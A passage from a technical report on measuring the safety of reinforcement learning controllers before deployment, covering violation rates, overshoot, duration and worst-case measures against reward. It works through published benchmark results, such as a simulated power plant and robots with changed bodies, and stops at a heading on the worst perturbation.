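# Measuring the safety of reinforcement learning controllers before deployment: violation rate, overshoot and worst-case violation alongside reward

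## What is measured: reward, cost and the ways to count a violation

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program uses a numerical score to learn by trial and error how to control a system such as a robot, a house's heating, an insulin pump or a power plant. Training usually happens in a simulator and produces a controller, or policy, which is a rule that turns sensor readings into actions. Before engineers connect the controller to real equipment, they usually stop its learning ("freeze" it) and run tests on it.

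Researchers most often report the score from those runs. But most physical systems also have limits, such as the highest temperature a pipe can withstand or the blood sugar level at which a patient loses consciousness, and a controller can earn a high score while breaking them. Testers therefore also need to measure how often the controller breaks a limit, by how much and for how long.

### Reward, return and cost

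At each time step, a controller receives an observation of the system and selects an action. The simulator then advances the system and gives a reward, a number that is higher when the system behaves as the designer wants. One run is an episode, such as a day of heating or one attempt by a robot to cross a room, and the sum of its rewards is the return. Training algorithms usually shrink later rewards by a discount factor slightly below one, so that early rewards count more, but research papers mostly report the average undiscounted return per episode. In *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*, Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester (2019) argued that this average is enough only when return is all that matters, and that on real systems respecting safety limits can matter much more.

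The mathematical model of the loop is the Markov decision process: a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function, and the probabilities of moving from one state to the next given the action. The usual way to add limits is the constrained Markov decision process, for which Eitan Altman's 1999 book laid the foundations. It has a second signal next to the reward, the cost, which might be 1 for every step in an unsafe state and 0 otherwise. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, write the aim as

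$$\max_\pi J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_c(\pi) \le d$$

where $\pi$ is the controller, $J$ its expected return, $J_c$ its expected total cost per episode, and $d$ the budget. A system with several limits gets several costs, each with its own budget.

During training, many algorithms multiply the cost by a weight $\lambda$, the Lagrange multiplier, and subtract the result from the reward. They raise $\lambda$ when the average cost is above the budget, which penalises unsafe behaviour more heavily, and lower it when the average cost is below the budget.

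The constraint applies to an average, so a controller can satisfy it and still have a very bad episode. A controller with zero cost in 99 episodes and a cost of 1,000 in the hundredth has an average cost of 10, which is within a budget of 25. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists seven ways in which researchers state a safety constraint. Some cap the expected total cost or the expected number of steps in unsafe states. Another caps the probability that an episode contains any unsafe step, and the strictest require every step to stay within the limit with certainty. These measures can give very different values for the same controller. If one episode in a hundred has 100 unsafe steps and the rest have none, the expected number of unsafe steps is 1 per episode, while the probability of an unsafe episode is only 1%. Saying that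 a controller satisfies its constraint therefore means little without specifying which kind of constraint it is.

### Frequency, depth and duration

Suppose a tester watches one quantity, $x_t$ at step $t$, over an episode of $T$ steps, and it should stay at or below a limit $L$. The excess at each step is $e_t = \max(0,\, x_t - L)$. The basic measures all follow from it:

- The per-step violation rate is the share of steps above the limit, $\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \mathbf{1}[e_t > 0]$, where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not.
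- The per-episode violation rate is the share of episodes that break the rule. Over $N$ episodes with total costs $C_i$ and budget $d$, it is $\frac{1}{N}\sum_i \mathbf{1}[C_i > d]$.
- Summed excess is $\sum_t e_t$.
- Peak violation is $\max_t e_t$.
- The longest unbroken violation is the largest number of consecutive steps with $e_t > 0$.

Papers define a violating episode differently. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) uses the budget rule above, so an episode may contain some unsafe steps and still pass. It also counts episodes during training, so its rate describes the learning process rather than the frozen controller. *SafeManip* (2026), a benchmark for robot arms, fails an episode if the robot violates any monitored safety property, and notes that this rate does not distinguish one brief lapse from sustained or repeated violation. It therefore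 also reports the mean number of violating steps per episode, which is comparable between controllers only if their episodes are about equally long.

The average depth of a violation also depends on which episodes are counted in the denominator. The ADRC paper's "violation magnitude" is the mean amount over budget among violating episodes only. Averaging over all episodes gives the excess cost, which *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) expresses as the violation rate times the violation magnitude.

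### Two meanings of "overshoot"

The word "overshoot" is ambiguous. In control engineering, it means setpoint overshoot, which is how far a quantity runs past its target after a change. In safe reinforcement learning, it often means constraint overshoot, the amount by which a controller's average cost exceeds the budget, $\max(0,\, J_c - d)$.

Agyei, Sarhadi and Polani (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in Applied Control*, use the engineering sense of overshoot. They trained four reinforcement learning algorithms with the same reward on a simulated chemical reactor and reported overshoot alongside settling time and integrated error. Two of the resulting controllers had the same integrated squared error, 1.2, but one had no overshoot and the other overshot its target by 34.5%. Whether the second controller is unsafe depends on where the limit lies. If the controlled quantity starts at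 0 and the target is 100, it peaks at 134.5, which exceeds a limit of 120 but not one of 140.

In the benchmark *CRAX* (2026), by contrast, an algorithm has an average overshoot of "more than the full budget" on a task with a simulated humanoid. This means that the amount by which the algorithm's cost exceeded the budget, averaged over the whole of training, was larger than the budget itself. No target value is involved. A reader who assumed the engineering sense would picture a robot briefly moving too fast, which is a different problem. The rest of this report keeps the two terms separate.

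### Two controllers with the same score

An invented example shows how the measures can rank the same controllers differently. The limit is 10, and two controllers each run for one ten-step episode and earn a return of 100. Controller A is at 11 for five consecutive steps and within the limit for the rest. Controller B jumps to 15 on one step and is otherwise within the limit.

| Measure | A | B | Better controller |
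|---|---|---|---|
| Return | 100 | 100 | tie |
| Per-step violation rate | 50% | 10% | B |
| Episodes with any violation | 1 of 1 | 1 of 1 | tie |
| Summed excess | 5 | 5 | tie |
| Peak violation | 1 | 5 | A |
| Longest unbroken violation | 5 steps | 1 step | B |
| Return minus 1 per unit of excess | 95 | 95 | tie |

Every entry in the last column is correct. If the quantity is the temperature of a part that weakens the longer it stays too hot, B is probably the better choice. If it is the pressure in a vessel that bursts at 14, only A is acceptable.

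The tie in the last row holds for any penalty weight, because both controllers lose five times the weight. Changing the form of the penalty breaks the tie, and the form chosen determines which controller scores higher. A penalty of 1 per unsafe step gives A 95 and B 99, while a penalty on the square of the excess gives A 95 and B 75.

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, used simulation to test models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot movements. They point out that when the force limit is 200 newtons, a yes-or-no verdict counts a 201-newton contact the same as a 500-newton impact. They therefore added a severity index, which divides the excess over the limit by a fixed scale (200 newtons in this case), caps the result at 1, takes the worst value in each episode and averages over episodes. The 201-newton contact scores 0.005 and the 500-newton impact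 scores 1.

Among 18 models on tabletop tasks, OpenVLA-7B had the lowest share of episodes that were successful but unsafe (10.8%), but it was third worst on the severity index. This is partly because many of its unsafe episodes were also failures, which the first measure excludes. The index is also incomplete, because its cap gives forces of 400 and 4,000 newtons the same score and it does not include duration.

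One solution is to fail an episode if it exceeds the threshold on any of several measures. *Risk-Triggered Search* (2026) does this for a simulated disk that has to move between two rooms without cutting into the walls. An episode counts as violating if the disk goes more than 0.501 pixels deep in a single step, if the summed depth exceeds 1.001 pixels, or if the disk stays inside the wall for three consecutive steps. Under a similar rule with thresholds of 3 for depth and three steps for duration, A would fail on duration and B on depth. This is stricter than using any one measure, but the pass-or-fail verdict again omits which threshold the controller broke and by how much.

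### A power plant with a yes-or-no cost

In *A Safe Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Supervisory Control of Power Plants*, Sun, Khairy and colleagues (2024) faced the problem of severity in a more serious setting, a simulated 320-megawatt nuclear plant cooled by molten salt. The controller sets the plant's power output to follow changing demand from the grid, and must keep one temperature at a heat exchanger above a minimum and another below a maximum. The aim is to spare components the stress of repeated heating and cooling during routine operation.

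Sun and colleagues assign a cost of 1 for each constraint broken at a step and 0 otherwise. Because this cost does not measure how far a temperature strays, they report three figures: a score (the reward for following demand, minus the costs), the mean distance of violation, and the share of time in violation. They compared a controller trained with learned multipliers against five trained with fixed penalty weights. They tested the main controller on 30 episodes.

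| Penalty weight | Score | Mean distance of violation | Share of time in violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | −251.84 | 0.000033 | 0.15% |
| 0.1 | −1,600.28 | 0.6652 | 36.98% |
| 0.2 | −746.00 | 0.2611 | 9.23% |
| 0.3 | −261.85 | 0.000051 | 0.39% |
| 0.4 | −258.42 | 0.000036 | 0.33% |
| 0.5 | −273.03 | 0.000095 | 0.49% |

The three columns rank the six controllers in the same order, so in this case the added measure would not have changed anyone's choice. It does change how bad the weaker controllers look. Lowering the weight from 0.3 to 0.2 multiplies the time in violation by about 24 and the distance by about 5,000. Replacing the weight of 0.4 with the learned weights cuts the time in violation by more than half but the distance by only about 8%.

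The table gives the distance without a unit, so a reader can compare rows but can't tell how many degrees it represents. A mean distance also doesn't show the peak, which is what matters for a component that fails at a known temperature. The comparison used only a simplified, fast model of the plant. When Sun and colleagues moved a retrained controller to the detailed simulator, its actions began to oscillate as one temperature neared its bound, and the oscillation made other parts of the plant unstable.

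### The case for a single score

When several measures disagree, a natural response is to set a fixed penalty for each kind of violation, subtract the penalties from the reward, and compare controllers by the total. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows exactly when a single reward can express a goal, in the sense of ranking controllers just as the preferences behind the goal do. Those preferences must be complete and free of cycles. They must satisfy "continuity", meaning that for any good, middling and bad outcome, there are odds at which a gamble between the good and the bad one is exactly as desirable as the middling one. They must also satisfy "independence", meaning that mixing two options with the same third option never reverses their order. One further condition governs how preferences carry over time.

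A penalty can encode any fixed trade-off. If each degree above the limit shortens a pipe's life by a known amount, the operator can set the penalty per degree to that amount. Penalizing long violations also requires a step counter as an input to the reward function. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue against fixed penalties for non-negotiable requirements, but they accept them for soft preferences and for quantities without a clear threshold, where a hard limit would impose a more precise boundary than the problem has.

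Bowling and colleagues show, however, that constrained problems, which set a budget instead of a fixed trade-off, can break both independence and continuity. As a made-up example of breaking independence, suppose the budget is an average cost of 5. Controller P has a return of 80 and a cost of 5, and controller Q has a return of 100 and a cost of 7, so P is preferred because Q is over budget. Now suppose a coin toss before each episode decides whether the controller runs or the machine idles, with a return of 0 and a cost of 1. P then averages a return of 40 and a cost of 3, and Q averages a return of 50 and a cost of 4. Both are within budget, so Q is now preferred, a reversal that no single reward can produce.

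Combining reward and cost into a single score can fail to distinguish a compliant controller from one that breaks the constraint, even when the cost is weighted by the correct Lagrange multiplier. Szepesvári (2020), in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, gives a two-state counterexample to the argument that the right multiplier is enough because it converts cost into reward at the correct rate, and calls that argument seriously flawed. In a simplified version with a single choice, a robot can take a shortcut, which has a reward of 1 and a cost of 1, or wait, which has a reward and cost of 0. The average cost may be at most one third, so the best controller takes the shortcut a third of the time. With a penalty weight $\lambda$, the shortcut scores $1 - \lambda$ and waiting scores 0. The robot therefore maximizes its score by always taking the shortcut when $\lambda$ is below 1 and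 never taking it when $\lambda$ is above 1. When $\lambda$ is exactly 1, every mixture scores 0, including always taking the shortcut, which incurs three times the allowed cost. Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, likewise construct a problem in which no weighted sum of rewards can induce the best controller.

Even where a suitable weight exists, it can be hard to find. Ramirez and colleagues tried 20 penalty weights, spread over six orders of magnitude, on a classification task in which an average probability had to reach 70%. The 14 smallest weights left it at 54% or less, the six largest raised it to 75% or more, and none hit the target. They acknowledge that a finer search might have found one that did. With a learned multiplier, 15 of 20 settings on the same grid hit the target. This was not a control task, but the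 power-plant table may show the same difficulty. A weight of 0.5 gave more violations than 0.4, so a heavier penalty isn't reliably safer.

Penalising only the cost above the budget is a different method, which Ramirez and colleagues exempt from their criticism. According to *CSPO* (2026), smooth penalties of this type generally match the constrained problem only as the weight grows without bound. Certain non-smooth penalties match it at a finite weight under extra conditions, but large weights can make a controller overly cautious.

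These arguments are mostly about training. For judging a frozen controller, the more important objection is that a total hides what the controller gave up to reach it. Ramirez and colleagues note that lowering a penalty weight relaxes a safety requirement just as raising the permitted level does, yet it can pass for routine tuning. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) adds that summing the objectives leaves the developer, rather than the people with a stake in the system, to decide the trade-offs. Summing also fixes that decision early, whereas separate rewards leave room to change it when goals change, as *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) argues.

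A tester who has recorded $x_t$ at every step can also compute a penalised score later, with any weight and form. The reverse is impossible, because a score of 95 could come from five steps at 11 or one step at 15. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues therefore recommended splitting the reward into its components and counting violations of each constraint separately, and the follow-up study *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020) repeats the advice to track each objective individually. The count still needs a measure of depth beside it, because a count alone would give A five violations and B one without showing that B's was deeper.

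## Simulated tasks with a cost budget: how often, how far and how long

The most widely used tests of safe reinforcement learning give a simulated robot a cost budget. OpenAI released the first standard set, Safety Gym, in 2019, and Safety-Gymnasium added more robots, tasks and algorithms in 2023. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a goal and incurs cost when it enters a hazard zone. In the velocity tasks, a robot runs forward and incurs a cost of 1 for each step above a speed limit. The usual budget is 25 per episode, so in a velocity task of 1,000 steps a controller can exceed the limit on 2.5% of steps without going over budget.

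### Mean cost against a budget

Researchers who use these benchmarks usually report the trained controller's average return and average cost per episode, and compare the average cost with the budget. *CRAX* does the same. It runs each final controller for 128 episodes and counts the controller as safe if its mean cost is below 25.

A controller can pass this test and still go over budget in more than a third of its episodes. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* reports the mean cost and the percentage of episodes over budget for four trained controllers of a simulated swimming robot. One had a mean cost of 21.34 and exceeded the budget in 37.85% of episodes. Another had a slightly higher mean cost, 22.44, but exceeded the budget in only 28.02% of episodes, so choosing between the two by mean cost would favor the one that goes over budget more often.

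The averaging method can also remove the worst results. *CSPO* reports an interquartile mean, which drops the highest and lowest quarters of the values before averaging. This is a reasonable way to keep a few freak runs from distorting the average return, but when applied to cost it drops the runs with the highest costs, which a safety engineer most needs to see.

### Budgets that differ between deployments

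Mean cost becomes even less informative when the budget varies. Suppose one deployment has a budget of 2 and another has 14. A controller with costs of 1 and 13 has a mean cost of 7 and stays within both budgets. A controller with a cost of 6 in each has a lower mean but exceeds the first budget.

This situation arises in *Algorithm Distillation for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning*, in which Kwon, Moeini, Zhang and Feng tested in-context agents. These are controllers that keep learning about a task after their neural network's weights are frozen. The network's input includes a history of recent observations, actions, rewards and costs, so the controller can act differently in its fifth episode from its first.

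The tasks used five environments. DarkRoom is a 13-by-13 grid with a hidden goal and 50 hidden obstacles. In PointGoal and CarGoal, a robot with a broken distance sensor drives towards a goal and cannot detect hazards until it touches them. HalfCheetah and Ant are running robots with a speed limit that the controller has to discover. The test tasks differed from the training tasks. In DarkRoom and the driving tasks, for example, goals and hazards were mostly near the centre in training and mostly near the edge in testing.

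In each deployment, the controller attempted one test task for 50 episodes in DarkRoom, 20 in the driving tasks or 10 in the running tasks. The budget stayed fixed within a deployment but varied between deployments, from 1 to 15 in DarkRoom, 10 to 50 in the driving tasks and 0 to 15 in the running tasks. Every test task had 15 deployments, and Kwon and colleagues trained three controllers per method, each with a different random seed. The figures for Ant come from 13,500 episodes per method (30 speed limits × 15 deployments × 10 episodes × 3 seeds).

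The main comparison is between Safe AD and A-Lag. Safe AD learns to imitate a teacher that searches for the goal or the speed limit, then uses what it finds, while tracking its remaining budget. A-Lag has the same design plus a penalty on the predicted cost of each action. The penalty's weight is a Lagrange multiplier that starts each deployment at zero and adapts to the cost of each episode.

On PointGoal, A-Lag's mean cost was 9.69, below the smallest budget any deployment could have. Its constraint overshoot would therefore be zero, because that metric compares only the average cost with the budget. Yet 13.7% of its episodes went over budget, by about 28 on average.

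### Why the rate and the excess disagree

The reason lies in the way excess cost splits into two factors. Suppose $n$ out of $N$ episodes exceed their budgets, by amounts that add up to $S$. The other episodes add nothing to the sum, so the excess cost is

$$\frac{S}{N} = \frac{n}{N} \times \frac{S}{n}$$

where $n/N$ is the violation rate and $S/n$ is the average excess of a violating episode. With $C$ for an episode's cost and $B$ for its budget, the same identity is

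$$\mathbb{E}[\max(0, C - B)] = \Pr(C > B)\;\mathbb{E}[C - B \mid C > B].$$

It holds even if every episode has a different budget, because the calculation compares each cost with its own budget first and averages afterwards.

Here are the results for the two running robots. The last column divides the excess cost by the violation rate. CDT (Constrained Decision Transformer) is an older method that also receives a budget and a target return.

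| Robot | Method | Return | Mean cost | Episodes over budget | Excess cost | Average excess when over |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Safe AD | 350.9 | 5.55 | 35.6% | 2.17 | 6 |
| Ant | A-Lag | 286.4 | 4.08 | 18.4% | 2.23 | 12 |
| Ant | A-Lag, multiplier held at zero | 289.0 | 3.54 | 21.0% | 1.56 | 7 |
| Ant | CDT | 387.0 | 43.24 | 36.4% | 40.5 | 111 |
| HalfCheetah | Safe AD | 206.7 | 3.70 | 12.3% | 2.46 | 20 |
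| HalfCheetah | A-Lag | 218.5 | 3.59 | 15.8% | 1.99 | 13 |
| HalfCheetah | CDT | 284.9 | 22.06 | 23.9% | 20.2 | 85 |

In Ant, A-Lag went over budget about half as often as Safe AD but about twice as far each time, so their excess costs are almost the same. If every unit of cost does the same harm, the two are about equally safe. If an operator has to stop and inspect the robot after each over-budget episode, A-Lag is clearly better. If serious damage begins at 10 units over budget, Safe AD may be better, although we can't tell from its average overshoot of 6 how many of its episodes passed 10. Safe AD's return was also 64.5 higher.

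HalfCheetah shows the opposite pattern. A-Lag went over budget more often than Safe AD but by less, and its excess cost was lower. It also had a lower mean cost and a higher return, so a conventional report would have made A-Lag look safer and left out its extra violations.

CDT's results show most clearly why the violation rate shouldn't be used alone. In Ant, CDT went over budget about as often as Safe AD (36.4% of episodes against 35.6%), but when it did, it went over by about 111 on average, roughly 18 times as far. It also earned a higher return, so it would look like the better controller if only return and violation rate were reported. Kwon and colleagues did not tune CDT separately, so a better version may exist. A controller can also easily achieve a low violation rate while failing at its task. In DarkRoom, CDT had the lowest violation rate of the three methods, 10.8%, but almost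 never found the goal.

In Ant, fairly little of this is due to A-Lag's penalty. With the multiplier held at zero, the violation rate was already 21.0%, although that version has the same imitation training as Safe AD. Kwon and colleagues note that such differences can come from variation between training runs. Switching the multiplier on lowered the rate a little further but raised both the mean cost and the excess cost. One of the three seeds accounts for most of the rise in mean cost.

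Three seeds are also few. In *CRAX*, the 95% confidence interval of a final score extended on average about 40% either side of the mean with three seeds, and 22% with five. *CRAX* used different tasks and algorithms, but its intervals give an idea of the uncertainty. The training data also mattered. When Kwon and colleagues varied the share of examples from a strong teacher, A-Lag had a lower mean cost than Safe AD in only 16 of 25 combinations of environment and share. The numbers are better evidence that the measures can disagree than that either method is safer.

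The return in the table is the average over the last three episodes of a deployment, when the controller has had time to adapt, but the cost columns average over all ten. A-Lag's violation rate and excess cost both fell after the first episode in every environment. An operator who gets only one attempt therefore needs the first episode's results in a separate row.

The identity can also be used to check published figures. The printed formula for "violation magnitude" in the ADRC paper averages over violating episodes only, so multiplying the magnitude by the violation rate should give the excess cost. For one algorithm on a simulated racing car task, the paper lists a violation rate of 75.26%, a magnitude of 19.93 and a mean cost of 42.57. The product of the first two is 15.0, but the mean cost is 17.57 above the budget of 25, and the excess cost cannot be smaller than that because episodes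 below budget only lower the mean. The printed magnitude must therefore be an average over all episodes, which is the excess cost itself. The average over violating episodes would be about 26.5.

### How long a violation lasts

Neither factor of the excess cost depends on the order of the unsafe steps. Consider two invented episodes of 20 steps, in which 1 marks an unsafe step:

- 0 0 0 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0 0
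- 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 1 1 1 0 0 0 0 1 1 0 0 0 0

Both robots have a total cost of 8, so they have the same excess over any budget and the same share of unsafe steps. The first robot stays in the hazard zone for eight consecutive steps, while the second never stays for more than three. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) proposed a measure that distinguishes such cases, the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC).

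The calculation starts with the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps in each episode, divided by the length of the episode. That gives 0.40 for the first sequence and 0.15 for the second. Learning algorithms collect episodes in batches and update the controller after each batch, so the next step is to take the highest value in each batch. EMCC is the average of these maxima:

$$\text{EMCC} = \mathbb{E}_D\left[\max_{\tau \in D} \frac{d_\tau^{\max}}{l_\tau}\right]$$

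where $D$ is a batch, $\tau$ an episode in it, $d_\tau^{\max}$ the longest unsafe run and $l_\tau$ the episode's length. Eckel and colleagues calculated it separately for each third of training. To concentrate on the most prolonged violations, they can also restrict the average to the highest values, such as the top 10%.

They compared five algorithms, with three seeds each, on three Safety-Gymnasium tasks and four levels of a small task of their own, Circle2D. In Circle2D, a dot earns more reward the closer it gets to the centre of a forbidden circle. The best permitted position is in a corridor cut into the far side, so the dot has to go around the circle to reach it. Episodes last 50 steps and the cost budget is 5.

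At the hardest level, two algorithms, CPO and WCSAC, had the same cost rate over all of training, 0.11 per step. In the last third of training, their EMCC values were 0.20 and 0.50, equivalent to unbroken violations of 10 and 25 steps. WCSAC's training is meant to limit the cost of the worst half of episodes, so one might have expected it to do better. The cost rate did not show the difference in EMCC, which supports the argument for measuring duration.

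Other comparisons in the study are harder to interpret because the batches had different sizes. In Circle2D, CPO and another algorithm, TRPO-Lag, collected 10 episodes per batch, while the other three, including WCSAC, collected one. The worst of ten episodes is usually worse than a single episode, so CPO's advantage over WCSAC is more convincing because its larger batches put it at a disadvantage. The difference in batch size also weakens a second finding, from a Safety-Gymnasium task where robots drive in circles. TRPO-Lag had a much higher EMCC on that task than another algorithm, SAC-Lag, despite a lower cost rate, but TRPO-Lag's value came from the worst of 20 episodes and SAC-Lag's from one.

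A controller that ignores the constraint can also have a low EMCC. On three of the four Circle2D levels, TRPO-Lag learned to take the shortest route through the forbidden zone. Its EMCC in the last third of training was only about 0.2, but it ended with a mean cost of at least 9, over the budget of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

Dividing by episode length helps when a robot falls over and ends the episode early, because a short episode can otherwise have a deceptively low cost. In the one task where this happened, which used a hopping robot, TRPO-Lag had lower costs than another algorithm early in training but a higher EMCC, partly because its episodes were shorter. But 5 unsafe steps out of 10 and 500 out of 1,000 both score 0.5. For a motor that overheats after 30 seconds, the tester needs the longest violation in seconds, which is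 available from the same test records.

### Violations during training

Eckel and colleagues designed EMCC for controllers that are still learning, and a controller can behave very differently once it is frozen. On the hardest Circle2D level, CPO had shorter violations than WCSAC during training, but after training its mean cost was 8.28, over the budget, while WCSAC's was 0.01.

The ADRC paper has a similar reversal on a velocity task with the cheetah robot. The PDO algorithm went over budget in 31.95% of its training episodes, more than any of the other six algorithms, yet its final controllers had the lowest mean cost (5.77) and the highest return. Another algorithm, CUP, had a mean cost of 16.25 during training, but its final controllers averaged 28.57. These final costs varied widely between the three seeds, with a standard deviation of 21.15 for CUP, so the exact ranking is uncertain.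 The violation rate during training can also be lower than the final controller's. On the swimming robot, one algorithm went over budget in 6.95% of training episodes, and its final controller did so in 14.16%.

The violation rate over training episodes is the right measure when a robot learns on real equipment, because any episode may lead to a repair. But it is a poor substitute for testing the finished controller.

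*CSPO* also measures how long violations last during training. Its "time to safety" is the number of training epochs from the start of a violation until the average cost is back within budget. One epoch is 20,000 simulation steps, so the metric measures how long training takes to correct the controller, not how long a robot takes to leave a hazard zone. On the PointGoal navigation task, the new CSPO algorithm needed 3.1 epochs on average, or about 62,000 steps, while a standard method with a Lagrange multiplier needed 7.1. On the cheetah task, frequency and duration again gave different rankings. CSPO had fewer violations than a rival called APPO (about 40 against 84) but took longer to recover from them (8.2 epochs against 3.2). Time to safety is most useful for a system that keeps learning after deployment, because it helps engineers estimate how long a backup controller would have to take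 over after a bad update.

*CRAX* measures the total amount instead. Its cumulative violation takes the mean cost $\hat{C}(t)$ in evaluations at successive points in training, counts only the part above the budget $d$, and averages over the training period from $T_0$ to $T_1$:

$$\frac{1}{d\,(T_1 - T_0)}\int_{T_0}^{T_1} \max(\hat{C}(t) - d,\; 0)\, dt$$

Dividing by $d$ makes tasks with different budgets comparable, so this is a good measure of how much an algorithm exceeds the budget overall while learning. On the Humanoid Velocity task, three of the four constrained algorithms in this comparison exceeded the budget during training, although all four met it at the end. However, the formula averages over episodes before it subtracts the budget. With a budget of 25, if half the episodes in an evaluation cost 0 and half cost 50, the mean is 25 and the evaluation adds nothing to the measure,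 even though the excess cost is 12.5.

Violations during training do no damage if the controller learns in a simulator and is frozen before deployment. They still matter if the cost was swinging above and below the budget when training ended, because the final controller's safety then depends on when the engineers stopped training. Averaging over the end of training can hide this. The "final" results in *CSPO* cover the last 100 of 500 epochs, during which the controller kept changing. An engineer would install only one of those hundred versions, so that version needs its own test episodes.

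## Simulated robots whose bodies or surroundings change after training

A controller that keeps to its constraints in the simulator where it learned may violate them if a joint stiffens with wear or a limb is heavier than the model assumed. In *Robust Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control with Model Misspecification* (2020), Mankowitz, Calian and colleagues at DeepMind introduced a test for this problem that works in almost any simulator. They trained a controller on one version of a robot, changed a physical property such as the length of a limb, and measured return and constraint overshoot on the altered robot. To their knowledge, nobody had studied how such changes affect whether a controller keeps to its constraints.

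### Testing on unseen bodies

The study has six tasks. In three, a cart must swing a hinged pole upright and balance it, and the altered property is the pole's mass, the joint's damping or the slider's damping. In two, a two-legged walker gets shorter thighs or a longer torso, and in the last, a four-legged robot gets longer shins. Each task has one safety constraint, such as a limit on joint speed. An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and the highest possible return is 1,000. Mankowitz and colleagues tested every controller on nine values of the altered property that were not used in training (ten for the four-legged robot) and averaged the results over five seeds.

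In an initial test, controllers trained with an ordinary constrained algorithm met their constraints on average in the original simulator. As the robot's properties moved away from their original values, return fell and overshoot rose.

The main comparison is between training methods that prepare for such changes to different degrees. At each step, the training program simulates the next state for the original robot and for two altered ones. A "robust" method then learns from the least favourable of the three predictions for the return, the cost or both. The table shows results for controllers that used D4PG, a standard learning algorithm, averaged over all tasks and all unseen values.

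| Controller | Prepared for the worst case in | Return | Overshoot | Penalised return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-D4PG | neither | 673.2 | 0.18 | 491.5 |
| R-D4PG | return | 707.8 | 0.17 | 542.0 |
| RC-D4PG | cost | 684.3 | 0.11 | 578.6 |
| SR3C-D4PG | cost (average case for return) | 723.1 | 0.12 | 601.0 |
| R3C-D4PG | both | 734.5 | 0.10 | 635.2 |

Cost and budget are measured per step. Each step costs 0 or 1, so R-D4PG's overshoot of 0.17 means about 170 unsafe steps per episode beyond the budget. Some budgets allow many violations. The cart may break its constraint on 11.5% of steps and the walker on 10%, but the four-legged robot may exceed its joint limits on 70%.

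### Penalised return and the choice of weight

The last column combines the two before it:

$$R_{\text{penalised}} = R - 1000 \times \max(0,\, J_c - d)$$

Since the reward is at most 1 per step, a weight of 1,000 means that one unsafe step beyond the budget cancels one step of perfect performance. Mankowitz and colleagues describe this as an equal trade-off, but it follows from the scales of the two numbers, not from an estimate of how much harm an unsafe step does.

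This matters because the weight determines which of two controllers looks better. R-D4PG has a higher return than RC-D4PG (707.8 against 684.3). RC-D4PG has the lower overshoot (0.11 against 0.17) and, at a weight of 1,000, the higher penalised return (578.6 against 542.0). The two tie when the extra return exactly pays for the extra overshoot. Recovering the overshoots to four decimals from the other two columns gives

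$$w = \frac{707.79 - 684.30}{0.1658 - 0.1057} \approx 391$$

R-D4PG scores higher below that weight, and RC-D4PG scores higher above it. With DMPO, the second learning algorithm in the study, the ranking of the corresponding pair of controllers reverses at a weight of about 178.

An operator can use the break-even weight without knowing exactly how much harm a violation does. At a weight of 391, each unsafe step beyond the budget cancels 0.39 of a perfect step. R-D4PG is the better choice if the harm is smaller than that, as it may be when an unsafe step only adds a little wear to a bearing, and RC-D4PG is better if the step could break a motor. The operator should judge the harm before seeing the results, because anyone who has seen them knows which controller a given weight favours. Researchers could also publish the break-even weight next to return and overshoot, so that readers with different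 equipment can decide for themselves.

The break-even weight of 391 is uncertain because the two returns differ by 23.5, while the study gives them spreads of ±65 and ±84. If the true difference were 50, the break-even weight would be about 830, and if RC-D4PG's true return were the higher one, it would score better at every weight. On these averages, R3C-D4PG has both the highest return and the lowest overshoot, so it ranks first whatever the weight.

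### Clipping before or after averaging

Constraint overshoot can also let a cautious episode offset an unsafe one, whatever the weight. Like the cumulative violation in *CRAX*, it averages over episodes before replacing a negative difference with zero ("clipping"). With the cart's budget of 0.115, two episodes with costs of 0 and 0.2 have an average cost of 0.1, so the overshoot is 0 even though the second episode had 85 unsafe steps too many. Clipping each episode first would give excesses of 0 and 0.085, with an average of 0.0425.

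In general, for an episode's cost $C$ and a budget $d$,

$$\max(0,\; \mathbb{E}[C] - d) \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\max(0,\; C - d)]$$

The right-hand side is the excess cost used earlier for tasks with a cost budget. The two sides are equal only if all episodes fall on the same side of the budget (or exactly on it). Otherwise the gap between them is the smaller of the average excess and the average unused budget. In the example these are 0.0425 and 0.0575, so the gap equals the entire excess and the left-hand side is zero. Late clipping therefore understates the excess cost of a controller whose cost swings widely around the budget.

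*Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs* (Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta, 2020) makes the same point about algorithms that are still learning. A bound on the clipped sum of violations implies a bound on the plain sum, but the reverse is false. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (2024) calls the effect "error cancellations" and notes that an algorithm can score perfectly on the plain sum while it keeps violating constraints in some episodes and offsetting those violations with extra caution in others. Both papers clip once per episode, but they clip the current controller's expected cost, so lucky and unlucky runs of the same controller can still cancel out.

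Cancellation can also happen between perturbations. A controller with an average cost of 0.03 on a light pole and 0.2 on a heavy one averages exactly 0.115 over the two, so it has no overshoot if the tester averages over poles before clipping. The safest order is to clip every episode, average over the episodes of each perturbation, and then average over perturbations and seeds.

### The worst perturbation

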